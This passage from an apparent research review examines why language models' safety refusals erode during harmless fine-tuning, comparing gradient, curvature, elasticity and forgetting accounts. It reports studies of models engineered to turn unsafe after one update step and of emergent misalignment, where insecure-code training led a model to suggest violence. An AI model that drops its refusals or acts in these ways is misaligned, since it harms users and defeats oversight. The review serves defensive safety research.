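Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients point back toward the model as it was before safety training. They compared each example's gradient with the difference between the base and aligned models' parameters, using the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each component. In parts of the last layer, larger gradients matched this difference slightly better, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation, and they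 found no effect in the middle layers.

The sign of the cosine is also a problem. The paper's formula compares the gradient itself with the direction back to the base model, but training subtracts the gradient. If a gradient points toward the base model, a small step on that example therefore moves the parameters away from it. Unless the code reverses the sign, the positive cosines in Qwen 2.5 are evidence against the explanation they are meant to support. Bach and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and their filter doesn't depend on it.

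### Short answers and mismatched formats

Large gradients often come from a mismatch in format between the training answer and the model's usual answer. In the 10,000 Dolly examples that Bach and colleagues examined, the group with the largest gradients contained many classification tasks and questions about a given passage. An aligned model asked for the capital of France might write a polite sentence, while the training answer is just "Paris". The model gives that answer a low probability, so the loss and the gradient are large even though the content is harmless.

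*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to individual tokens. The first token of an answer tends to have a high loss because the preceding text doesn't show what style the answer will take. In short answers, the marker that ends the reply also has a high loss, because the model gives a high probability to continuing. If these two tokens each have a loss of 5 and every other token has a loss of 1, a four-token answer, counting the end marker, has an average loss of 3. In a 200-token answer, the end marker is easier to predict, and if its loss is also 1, the average is 1.02. Long answers also average the gradients of many tokens, which partly cancel.

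Short answers aren't necessarily dangerous, however. Wang and colleagues sorted Dolly examples by length and fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters on groups of 1,000. Fine-tuning on the group with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, led to the lowest attack success rate, 1.8%.

They also tested an existing risk score based on gradient size, with an adjustment for answer length. For each of three models and two datasets, they fine-tuned a separate copy on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest. The score never ranked all five groups correctly by the damage they did. In three of the six cases, the group with the highest scores did less damage than the group with the lowest.

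This is hard to reconcile with the steady relationship that Bach and colleagues propose. The two papers had only one model in common, Llama 3.1, and used different training settings. The length adjustment also means that Wang and colleagues weren't testing gradient size alone. But a gradient can be large because an example teaches the model to comply with anything or because it teaches the model to answer in one word, and size doesn't distinguish between these cases.

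### Filtering by alignment with unsafe answers

Reddy and colleagues used gradient alignment to filter Tulu 3, a post-training dataset of 939,343 examples. As a reference, they clustered the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from a safety dataset. They scored each Tulu example by how well its gradient matched the nearest cluster, then removed the 20% with the highest scores. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

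A whole network's gradient is too large to store for each of a million examples. Reddy and colleagues therefore calculated gradients in a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, used just its last four blocks, and compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 numbers. Collecting all the gradients took about an hour on eight processors.

They then trained models from three families on the filtered data and attacked them with GCG, an automated method that adds a string of tokens to a request to make the model comply. For comparison, they removed the same share of examples at random, with a language model that judged how unsafe the text looked, and with their own version of the score from He, Xia and Henderson. These are the attack success rates:

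| Training data | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Olmo 2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Removal by a language model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| He, Xia and Henderson's score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

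SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every model. It also did best against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, though its improvement over the full data was smaller for that attack, between 3 and 7 percentage points. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full data. The gradients came from a small Qwen model, so its ranking of the examples carried over to other model families.

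The attack success rate depends heavily on how many examples are removed. In the small Llama model, it fell from 38.0% to 30.3% as the share removed rose to 20%, but was back up to 39.0% at 40%. The language-model judge did best at 10% removal, where the rate was 35.0%, so comparing every method at 20% somewhat exaggerates the advantage of gradients.

The reversal may occur partly because the filter also discards refusals. It removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests, compared with about half that rate for Tulu 3 as a whole. One of the removed answers is only an apology and a refusal. A refusal's gradient can resemble that of an unsafe answer because the two share a subject.

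Tulu 3 teaches some refusals and may erode others, and Reddy and colleagues report attack success rates only after training. A lower rate could mean that the filtered data preserved more of the model's existing refusals or that it taught refusals better, which makes the experiment harder to interpret as a test of durability.

The examples that the filter removed may suggest which kinds of training data weaken refusals. In a set of mathematics problems solved with code, the filter more often removed examples containing a failed program run. It also removed simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems more often than tasks with a longer setup. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these findings are correlations. One direct test would be to remove only the examples with failed program runs and retrain.

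### Drift toward harmful training

Wang and colleagues tracked the parameters throughout fine-tuning instead of only the first gradient. They first trained a copy of each model on unsafe answers and called the resulting change in its parameters the danger direction. Preference training on safe answers gave them a safety direction. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far its parameters moved along each direction.

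In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the parameters moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Safety declined much less steadily. When the Qwen 3 model trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the safety score that a reward model assigns to its answers fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. A model can therefore look nearly undamaged shortly before it loses most of its refusals.

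The "danger direction" may be less specific to harm than its name suggests. Training on unsafe answers teaches a model to give unsafe content, but also to imitate a new set of answers and comply with whatever it is asked. Harmless fine-tuning also teaches imitation and compliance, so we should expect some movement in a shared direction. Comparing the danger direction with the direction produced by a different harmless dataset would show how much of the movement is specific to harm.

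The risk score that Wang and colleagues derived from these directions deliberately ignores size. For each part of the network, they calculated the step that one example would cause, rescaled it to length 1, and subtracted its match with the safety direction from its match with the danger direction. The example's score is the sum of these differences over all parts. They tested it with the same five groups of 1,000 examples as the size-based score. For Qwen 3 and Dolly, the attack success rates from the highest-scoring group to the lowest were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. Without the rescaling, the rates were 13%, 32%, 41%, 17% and 1%, so the score no longer ranked the groups correctly.

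Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the score put all five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 cases. This result overstates the score's reliability. The score depends on which saved version of the model supplies the gradients, and Wang and colleagues sometimes used the outcome to help choose that version. They normally used the one whose safety was changing fastest, but sometimes chose a lower-ranked one when the first choice didn't give consistent predictions.

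The rankings did transfer to other models. Scores from Llama 3.1 ordered the groups correctly for Qwen 3, and scores from Qwen 3 ordered them correctly for Llama 3.1 and larger Qwen models.

A reward model that scored each example only on the safety of its text separated the highest-scoring group from the lowest by an average of 43.8 percentage points, close to the gradient score's 49.9. It was much worse at ordering the groups in between. Still, some of the risk in supposedly harmless datasets seems to be visible in their content.

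He, Xia and Henderson's method did poorly in this comparison. In three of the six cases, the examples it rated most dangerous did less damage than those it rated safest. Using it to filter Tulu 3 also gave little or no benefit in the three smaller models. These results don't contradict the original finding, because a score can identify the 100 worst examples in a dataset without ranking the other thousands correctly. Neither re-test followed the original method exactly, since Reddy and colleagues used far more reference answers, and Wang and colleagues describe using the gradient of the whole answer instead of its first ten tokens.

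### Removing the conflict during training

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can change the gradients instead of the data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this with gradient surgery, which requires a small set of safety examples. At each step, they calculate one gradient *u* for the customer's task and another, *a*, for safety. If the dot product *u* · *a* is negative, a step on the task would make safety worse, so they replace *u* with

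*u*′ = *u* − (*u* · *a* / |*a*|²) *a*

which removes the part of *u* that opposes *a*. For example, let *u* = (3, −1) and *a* = (0, 2). Their dot product is −2 and |*a*|² is 4, so *u*′ = (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The model still learns what the first parameter contributes to the task. The method then adds the safety gradient, giving a combined gradient of (3, 2).

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples mixed into the data. When these made up 25% of the data, ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 53.8%. Mixing in 100 safety examples without gradient surgery reduced it to 37.5%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2%. Accuracy on the reviews was about 94% with all three methods.

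Surgery accounts for only part of that improvement. SafeGrad also replaces the usual safety objective, imitating written refusals, with one that keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original model's on harmful requests. With 20% harmful data, mixing in safety examples gave a rate of 32.7%, surgery with the usual objective gave 11.7%, and surgery with the new objective gave 4.4%. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% isn't due to surgery alone either, because SafeGrad includes a full safety gradient in every step. The main experiments don't test the new objective without surgery.

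The average task gradient had a cosine of −0.16 with the safety gradient when all the customer's data were harmful, −0.05 when 25% were harmful, and 0.02 when the data were clean. On average, then, harmless training didn't oppose the safety gradient, so surgery would have had little to remove. Yet harmless data can still erode refusals, so the damage must come from a minority of examples, from changes that build up over many steps, or from both. The main SafeGrad experiments always included at least 5% harmful data, so they don't show whether surgery preserves refusals when all the data are harmless.

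### Agreement in the later data

Hsiung and colleagues found evidence that similarity among the later examples also matters. They sorted Alpaca's examples into 20 clusters by the activity each produced inside Llama 2. Fine-tuning the model on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists raised the attack success rate to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 examples chosen, following He, Xia and Henderson, for their similarity to harmful ones. With examples from Dolly, the corresponding rates were 68.7% and 52.3%.

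Gradient agreement could explain this, since similar gradients reinforce one another when averaged and can move a model much further in one direction. But Hsiung and colleagues compared internal activity, not gradients. The Alpaca cluster also consisted of lists, a format already linked to damage, so similarity and format may each have contributed.

These studies therefore measured quite different things:

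| Study | Size | Alignment | Agreement among examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Xia and Henderson | No | With harmful answers and refusals | No |
| Bach and colleagues | Yes | Weak link with the direction of the base model | No |
| Reddy and colleagues | No | With unsafe answers | No |
| Wang and colleagues | As a rival score | With danger and safety directions | No |
| Yi and colleagues | No | Between the task and safety gradients | No |
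| Hsiung and colleagues | No | No | In later data, using internal activity |

None of them tested whether gradient agreement during the original safety training predicts durability. Hsiung and colleagues came closest, because they varied the safety data and then measured what survived. They started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each later task, they built one safety set from the 5,000 refusal examples most similar to the task's data, one from the 5,000 least similar, and one at random. These are the attack success rates before and after the later training:

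| Later training | All 7,774 safety examples | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Alpaca | 32.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Summaries of conversations | 29.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 100 requests for lists | 69.7% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 64.0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |

The models trained on different sets of 5,000 safety examples began about equally safe, so comparing them is a reasonable test of durability. Safety training lasted slightly better when its data was unlike the later task in three of the four cases, but not when the later task used harmful examples. The differences are small, perhaps because the most and least similar sets must share at least 2,226 examples. Training on all the safety data helped more than selecting 5,000 examples by similarity.

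The direction of the effect resembles that in Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy model, where a contrary example erases a lesson only if the two share a feature. The effect also gives a reason to doubt the durability claim. When Hsiung and colleagues compared smaller safety sets of 1,000 examples, the similarity scores in the least similar sets were more spread out, so those sets may have been more varied. If more varied safety data produce gradients that agree less, the refusals that lasted longest against harmless training came from the data with less gradient agreement. Calculating a coherence score for each safety set would test this.

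## Explanations from curvature and from the weight of pretraining

Harmless training can erode refusals, even though Yi and colleagues found that its average gradient is nearly perpendicular to the safety gradient. On the gradient-agreement account, the cause lies in how the model first learned to refuse. The main alternative explanations are the curvature of the loss, the volume of pretraining, and the forgetting that affects most things a neural network learns.

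### How harmless training can bend toward refusals

Gradients that start out perpendicular may not stay perpendicular. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) builds a theory on this point. It approximates the damage from a small parameter change Δ as ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in each direction alters the model's predictions on safety examples.

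If updates were random, refusals should be safe. Suppose refusals depend on 100 directions in a model with a billion parameters. A random update would put only about one ten-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Springer and colleagues argue that real updates have more structure, and they give three conditions under which harmless training damages refusals:

- Refusals depend on a few directions with sharp curvature, and the other directions hardly matter.
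- The new task's first gradient is nearly perpendicular to those directions.
- The new task's gradient turns toward those directions as training moves the model. They call this curvature coupling and measure its strength by γ.

A two-parameter example shows the effect. Let the refusal loss be 50*b*² and the new task's loss be −*a* − 0.2*ab*, with both parameters starting at 0. Changing *b* doesn't affect the task's loss while *a* is 0, so the first step raises only *a*. Once *a* is above 0, raising *b* also lowers the task's loss, so later steps raise both. After training time *t* (the number of steps times the step size), *a* is about *t* and *b* is about 0.1*t*². The refusal loss is then about 0.5*t*⁴, which is 0.002 at *t* = 0.25, 0.03 at *t* = 0.5 and 0.5 at *t* = 1.

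Springer and colleagues conclude that, under their three conditions, early damage grows at least in proportion to γ²*t*⁴. Doubling the training time *t* would multiply this lower bound by 16, so a smooth process could look like a sudden collapse.

The proof doesn't establish this rate, however. It subtracts an error term proportional to *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small, so the lower bound can fall below zero. The conclusion can fail if the refusal loss in the example is changed to 50(*b* − 0.1*a*²)². The sensitive direction and its curvature at the starting point stay the same, as does the path along which the task moves the parameters. But that path now follows the bottom of a curved valley, so the refusal loss at *t* = 1 is about 0.00005 instead of 0.5. An appendix adds a condition on how fast the sensitive directions rotate, which excludes this example, but the proof there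 subtracts the same *t*³ term.

The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues calculated gradients from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated F throughout the network. Some of this concentration was guaranteed if each answer supplied one gradient, because 100 gradients span at most 100 directions. They also didn't repeat the calculation on ordinary text, so the pattern may not be specific to safety.

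They then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and had another model rate the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
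| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by He, Xia and Henderson's method | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the final parameter change in each run. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the harmful examples and the bad advice from the ordinary datasets. It didn't clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples, which are the most relevant case because they contain nothing harmful but do a lot of damage. It didn't track harmfulness well with LoRA either. The paper says that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs left it unchanged or very slightly lower.

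None of these experiments measured curvature coupling, which distinguishes this theory from simpler ones. The final parameter change includes all movement toward the sensitive directions, whether the gradient pointed that way from the start or turned that way later.

### Flatness as protection

If sharp curvature makes refusals fragile, training a model so that its close variants also refuse should help. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by changing the objective in reinforcement learning. Their method maximizes the lowest expected reward among all models within a set KL divergence of the one in training. This works out to replacing the average reward with

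−λ log(average of e^(−*r*/λ))

where *r* is a reply's reward and a small λ gives more weight to bad replies. Suppose one model earns 1 on 90% of its replies and 0 on the rest, while another always earns 0.8. The first has the higher average, 0.9. With λ = 0.2, its score under the new objective is only about 0.45, while the second model's is still 0.8.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca or on mathematics problems, Mistral and Qwen models with this safety training refused more harmful requests than models with ordinary GRPO training. Mistral learned the mathematics about equally well either way (56.2% against 55.5%), so weaker learning doesn't explain why it kept refusing more. Adding sharpness-aware minimization to ordinary GRPO also preserved some safety, but less than this safety training did.

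This is good evidence that the shape of the loss around a trained model affects how durable its safety training is. It doesn't show that gradients turn toward directions that weaken refusals, because a flat region would also protect against an update that pointed in such a direction from the start.

Curvature also gives a reason to expect gradient agreement to make refusals *less* durable. When F is calculated from the safety examples' gradients, its sharpest direction holds at least a fraction α of the total curvature, where α is the coherence score. A high α therefore guarantees the kind of concentration that Springer and colleagues consider dangerous. A low α doesn't rule it out, because at an exact minimum the mean gradient and α are both zero, however sharp the curvature is.

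### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that later training lets a model spring back toward its pretraining, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor, since text it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A model with limited capacity has to divide it among its datasets, and the largest dataset gets most of it.

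Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller third set that disturbs the model. As the third set grows, compression of the other two worsens at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and stretches the softer one more.

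The main objection is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train on them one after another, and the theorem leaves out the order of training, the learning rate and the number of passes. If dataset size alone decided the outcome, 100 harmful examples would have little effect on a model trained on thousands of refusals, but they often remove most of its safety.

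To test "resistance", Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on replies written by later ones, and later checkpoints on replies written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This may mean models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they learn new behaviour. But the two directions use different replies, and those from earlier checkpoints may be easier to predict.

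To test for "rebound", they trained Gemma and Llama 2 models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. In Bach and colleagues' summary, the proposed reason is that deeper alignment takes a model further from its stable pretrained state, so the pull back is stronger.

A safer model can lose its safety faster without any pull toward pretraining. Unlikely replies produce larger gradients, so a safer model changes faster at first when trained on unsafe ones. This can't explain why it ends up less safe than a model that started out less safe, because if the two differed only in their log-odds of an unsafe reply, the safer one would never become the less safe one.

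The rebound result also fits poorly with the theorem, which implies that a larger alignment set should lose compression more slowly. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, however, the larger safety set did preserve more refusals, as the theorem predicts.

Evidence on model size is mixed too. Ji and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found faster initial declines in the larger ones. They also found faster initial declines in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Sabbaghi and colleagues, who fine-tuned on mathematics instead of unsafe replies, tested Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost less safety for the same KL divergence. The effect of size may therefore depend on the fine-tuning data.

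### Rebound without a pull toward pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound through the model's current outputs. Supervised training raises the probabilities of the words in the new data and lowers the probabilities of the words the model would otherwise have used. In the simplest version of their theory, this second effect changes the log-odds of a safe reply in proportion to

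−*p* *c*₊ + (1 − *p*) *c*₋

where *p* is the probability that the reply will be safe. The number *c*₊ is the chance that two independently sampled safe replies use the same next word, and *c*₋ is the same chance for unsafe replies.

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and unsafe replies have ten equally common openings, so *c*₋ is 0.1. If every refusal begins with the same word, *c*₊ is 1 and the rebound term is −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally common openings, the term is −0.08. The rebound term is therefore about 11 times as large in magnitude when refusals are uniform. The term becomes positive when a model is mostly unsafe, so unsafe behaviour can rebound too. The full theory also includes the effect of the new data, and it assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during training.

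In controlled safety experiments, Huang and colleagues found the pattern they had predicted for less varied data. After other training had weakened safe behaviour, their models also relearned it faster than they had first learned it. This fits the finding by Zhang, He and colleagues that a single refusal could restore refusals on many topics.

Huang and colleagues' theory conflicts with the gradient-agreement account, because the uniform openings that Labunets linked to gradient agreement should also strengthen the rebound.

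### Is it ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss of refusals may be another example. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models to about 73% accuracy on competition mathematics and then fine-tuned them on programming. Mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3% with ordinary GRPO, but only to 64.5% with the flatter objective, which had also protected refusals. The models learned programming equally well with both methods.

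Some forgetting is also reversible. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports Zheng and colleagues' finding that part of the apparent loss is "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented this.

Methods designed to prevent forgetting can also preserve refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 66.0% of the time. Two methods that use stored examples from earlier training kept the rate below 2%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to parameters with high Fisher information, reduced it only to 44.8%. This result fits the curvature account somewhat poorly, although standard elastic weight consolidation treats each parameter separately and can miss sensitive directions that combine many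 parameters.

Replaying stored refusals prevents forgetting and also adds new safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the two effects in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on programming, German summaries and science questions in sequence, mixing 500 stored examples into each task. When Mistral trained on the stored answers, its attack success rate ended 51.1 percentage points below its starting value, but its refusals of difficult harmless requests rose by 53.4 points.

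In another condition, the only constraint was to keep the model's raw scores for each possible word close to the original model's on the same examples. Attack success ended 5.4 points below its starting value, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.1 points. This is better evidence that forgetting was the problem, because keeping the model close to its old behaviour was enough to prevent most of the damage.

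Forgetting still doesn't explain why refusals seem more fragile than other abilities, as they did when Kim and colleagues added noise to a model's parameters. Curvature or narrow outputs could explain the difference.

### Identical behaviour, different responses to training

Two models can answer every question identically and still respond differently to the same training step. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing a model's answers can establish that it will stay safe after an update.

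The proof uses two linear layers that multiply an input by a matrix *W*₁ and then by *W*₂. Replacing these matrices with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹, where *A* is any invertible matrix, leaves every output unchanged because *A* and its inverse cancel. The replacement can still change the gradients, which depend on each layer separately.

For example, suppose a network outputs *uvx*, where *x* is the input and *u* and *v* are weights. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same outputs as setting *u* to 10 and *v* to 0.1. But a small training step changes the product *uv* in proportion to *u*² + *v*², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second network changes about 50 times as much.

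With more hidden units, *A* can also mix them, which gives control over what the network learns from the step. Bakman and colleagues prove that, for almost any harmless training batch, a suitable *A* makes the network produce a chosen forbidden output after one step. A layer with *h* hidden units can hide up to *h* − 1 such outputs. The proof covers training with squared error that updates only the last two layers, and it excludes special cases such as a batch the model already fits perfectly.

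To show that language models can have this weakness, Bakman and colleagues trained some to be safe at first but unsafe after one update step on 32 Alpaca examples. One such Llama model gave safe answers to 95.4% of a set of harmful requests before the step and 8.5% afterwards, while the original model stayed at about 97%. A step on mathematics problems lowered the modified model's rate only to 92.3%, and the training method failed at the smallest step size they tried. They report in a short summary of the work that the failure persists over hundreds of update steps.

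They don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases, but milder ones do occur. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models whose last stretch of pretraining used either web text or safety-related text. After supervised fine-tuning, the two kinds refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests. Preference training then eroded refusals less in the models that had seen the safety text. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the last stretch was only 500 million tokens, after about 50 billion tokens of earlier pretraining. Refusal rates after preference training were 69.1% with the safety text and 59.0% with the web text. Both versions had the same amount of pretraining, so the amount can't explain the difference.

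### What this means for gradient measures

Changes to how a network stores its weights can also affect gradient measures. Consider a network with output *v*(*u*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*x*₂) and all three weights equal to 1. Its two training inputs are (1, 0), with a target of 0, and (0, 1), with a target of −2. Both outputs are 1, so the errors are 1 and 3. For half the squared error, the gradients with respect to (*u*₁, *u*₂, *v*) are

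(1, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 3).

The first weight's gradients are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its GSNR is 1. The other two weights have GSNRs of 1 and 4. The mean gradient is (0.5, 1.5, 2), with a squared length of 6.5, and the mean squared length of the two gradients is 10. The coherence score is therefore 6.5/10, or 0.65.

Multiplying *u*₁ and *u*₂ by 10 and dividing *v* by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The first layer's gradients shrink to a tenth and the second layer's grow tenfold. The mean and standard deviation of each weight's gradient change by the same factor, so the weight's GSNR stays the same. The coherence score changes because it now depends almost entirely on the second layer.

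Mixing the weights can change both measures. Suppose the network stores *s* and *d* instead of *u*₁ and *u*₂, with *u*₁ = *s* + *d* and *u*₂ = *s* − *d*. The gradients with respect to (*s*, *d*, *v*) are then (1, 1, 1) and (3, −3, 3).

| Version of the same network | GSNR of each weight | Coherence score | Initial fall in training loss per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 4 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
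| First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | 1, 1, 4 | 0.80 | 400 |
| First layer ÷ 10, second × 10 | 1, 1, 4 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Sum and difference stored | 4, 0.25, 4 | 0.60 | 9 |

The first three versions have identical outputs and GSNRs, but the same small step lowers their losses at very different rates. A diagnostic based only on outputs and GSNR therefore can't predict how much a given training step will change a model. Rescaling doesn't change the coherence scores for separate layers, which stay at 0.5 and 0.8 here, but some ways of mixing weights would.

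Curvature has the same problem. In the earlier two-parameter example, suppose the model stores *c* = 10*b* instead of *b*. The refusal loss becomes 0.5*c*², so its curvature falls from 100 to 1. Gradient descent now moves *b* only a hundredth as far, so the damage is 10,000 times smaller. Sharpness and perpendicularity both depend on how the model is parameterised, even when its behaviour is the same.

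Gradient descent itself depends on how a network stores its weights, so these measures can still describe what a particular training run will do. But a difference in coherence scores between model families could reflect scale rather than learning. A fair comparison would use the same architecture and starting weights, report each layer separately, and include the optimizer and data of the later training. Measures of internal activity need similar care, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that replaying safe answers lowered attack success more than matching the original model's scores did, even though it rotated the refusal direction further.

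### Predictions that separate the accounts

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient agreement | Among equally safe models, those with higher agreement in safety training keep more refusals | No direct test |
| Curvature | The new task's gradient starts perpendicular to sensitive directions and turns toward them | Turning not measured, though flatter training helped |
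| Elasticity | More pretraining makes the same safety training fade faster | Supported in TinyLlama |
| Narrow outputs | Less varied safe replies fade faster | Supported in controlled safety experiments |
| Ordinary forgetting | Other recently learned skills fade in a similar way, and the same remedies work | Supported for mathematics |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A model might forget refusals for the same reason it forgets mathematics, but forget them faster because they are a narrow behavior or lie in a sharply curved region of the loss landscape.

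The two accounts disagree most clearly about the effect of varied wording. If uniform wording raises gradient agreement, the agreement account predicts that uniform refusals will last longer, while the narrow-output account predicts that they will fade sooner. Huang and colleagues' results favour the second prediction, but they didn't measure agreement between safety gradients. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one base model to refuse the same requests in either one wording or many, and record each layer's coherence score during training. They would then match the copies' attack success rates and give them the same harmless fine-tuning.

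## Narrow harmful training and honesty

If gradient agreement is a general predictor of how widely a trained behaviour spreads, it should help predict which behaviours other than refusal extend beyond their training examples. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In one example recounted in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

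Two controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for an educational purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. The model apparently learns something from whether the assistant is helping users by giving them flawed code they asked for or slipping it to users who didn't ask.

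How often the effect appears depends on the questions, the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the answers, because they found those answers interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 did.

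### Gradients before and after the misalignment

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients from the insecure-code dataset with those from the educational control. The two datasets have identical answers, so any difference had to come from the requests. Giordani measured the gradients only for the output weights of the last attention layer, in a Qwen model that had not been trained on the insecure code. Gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani takes this as evidence that the two framings could push the model in opposite directions.

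The method may have created much of that opposition, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. Suppose the insecure-code gradients are (10, 1) and the educational ones are (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would move the model in nearly the same direction. If the mean covers both datasets, it is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The comparison shows that framing affects the gradient, but not that the two datasets would train the model in opposite directions. It also doesn't suggest that similar gradients within a dataset predict emergent misalignment, since both datasets had them and only one causes it.

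In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers models give after training on it. They took a Qwen and a Mistral model that had become misaligned, asked them questions unrelated to code, and kept the clearly harmful answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how well each one's gradient matched the gradients of those answers.

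They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. For instance, if two insecure examples score 0.5 and 0.3 and two secure ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every insecure example scores higher than every secure one.

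| Model that supplies the gradients | Model that wrote the harmful answers | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

After training, Mistral's gradients link insecure code to harmful answers quite well, even when Qwen wrote the answers. Qwen's gradients link them only weakly, and when Mistral wrote the answers, the link reverses and secure code scores higher than insecure code about three times in four.

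Only the scores from before training matter for prediction, and they are close to chance. Reddy and colleagues also tested five sizes of Qwen without the insecure-code training, and none had an AUC above 0.59. A developer who used this method to screen the code before training would have learned very little. The method measures alignment with the harmful answers rather than agreement among the training examples.

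### Finding the examples responsible

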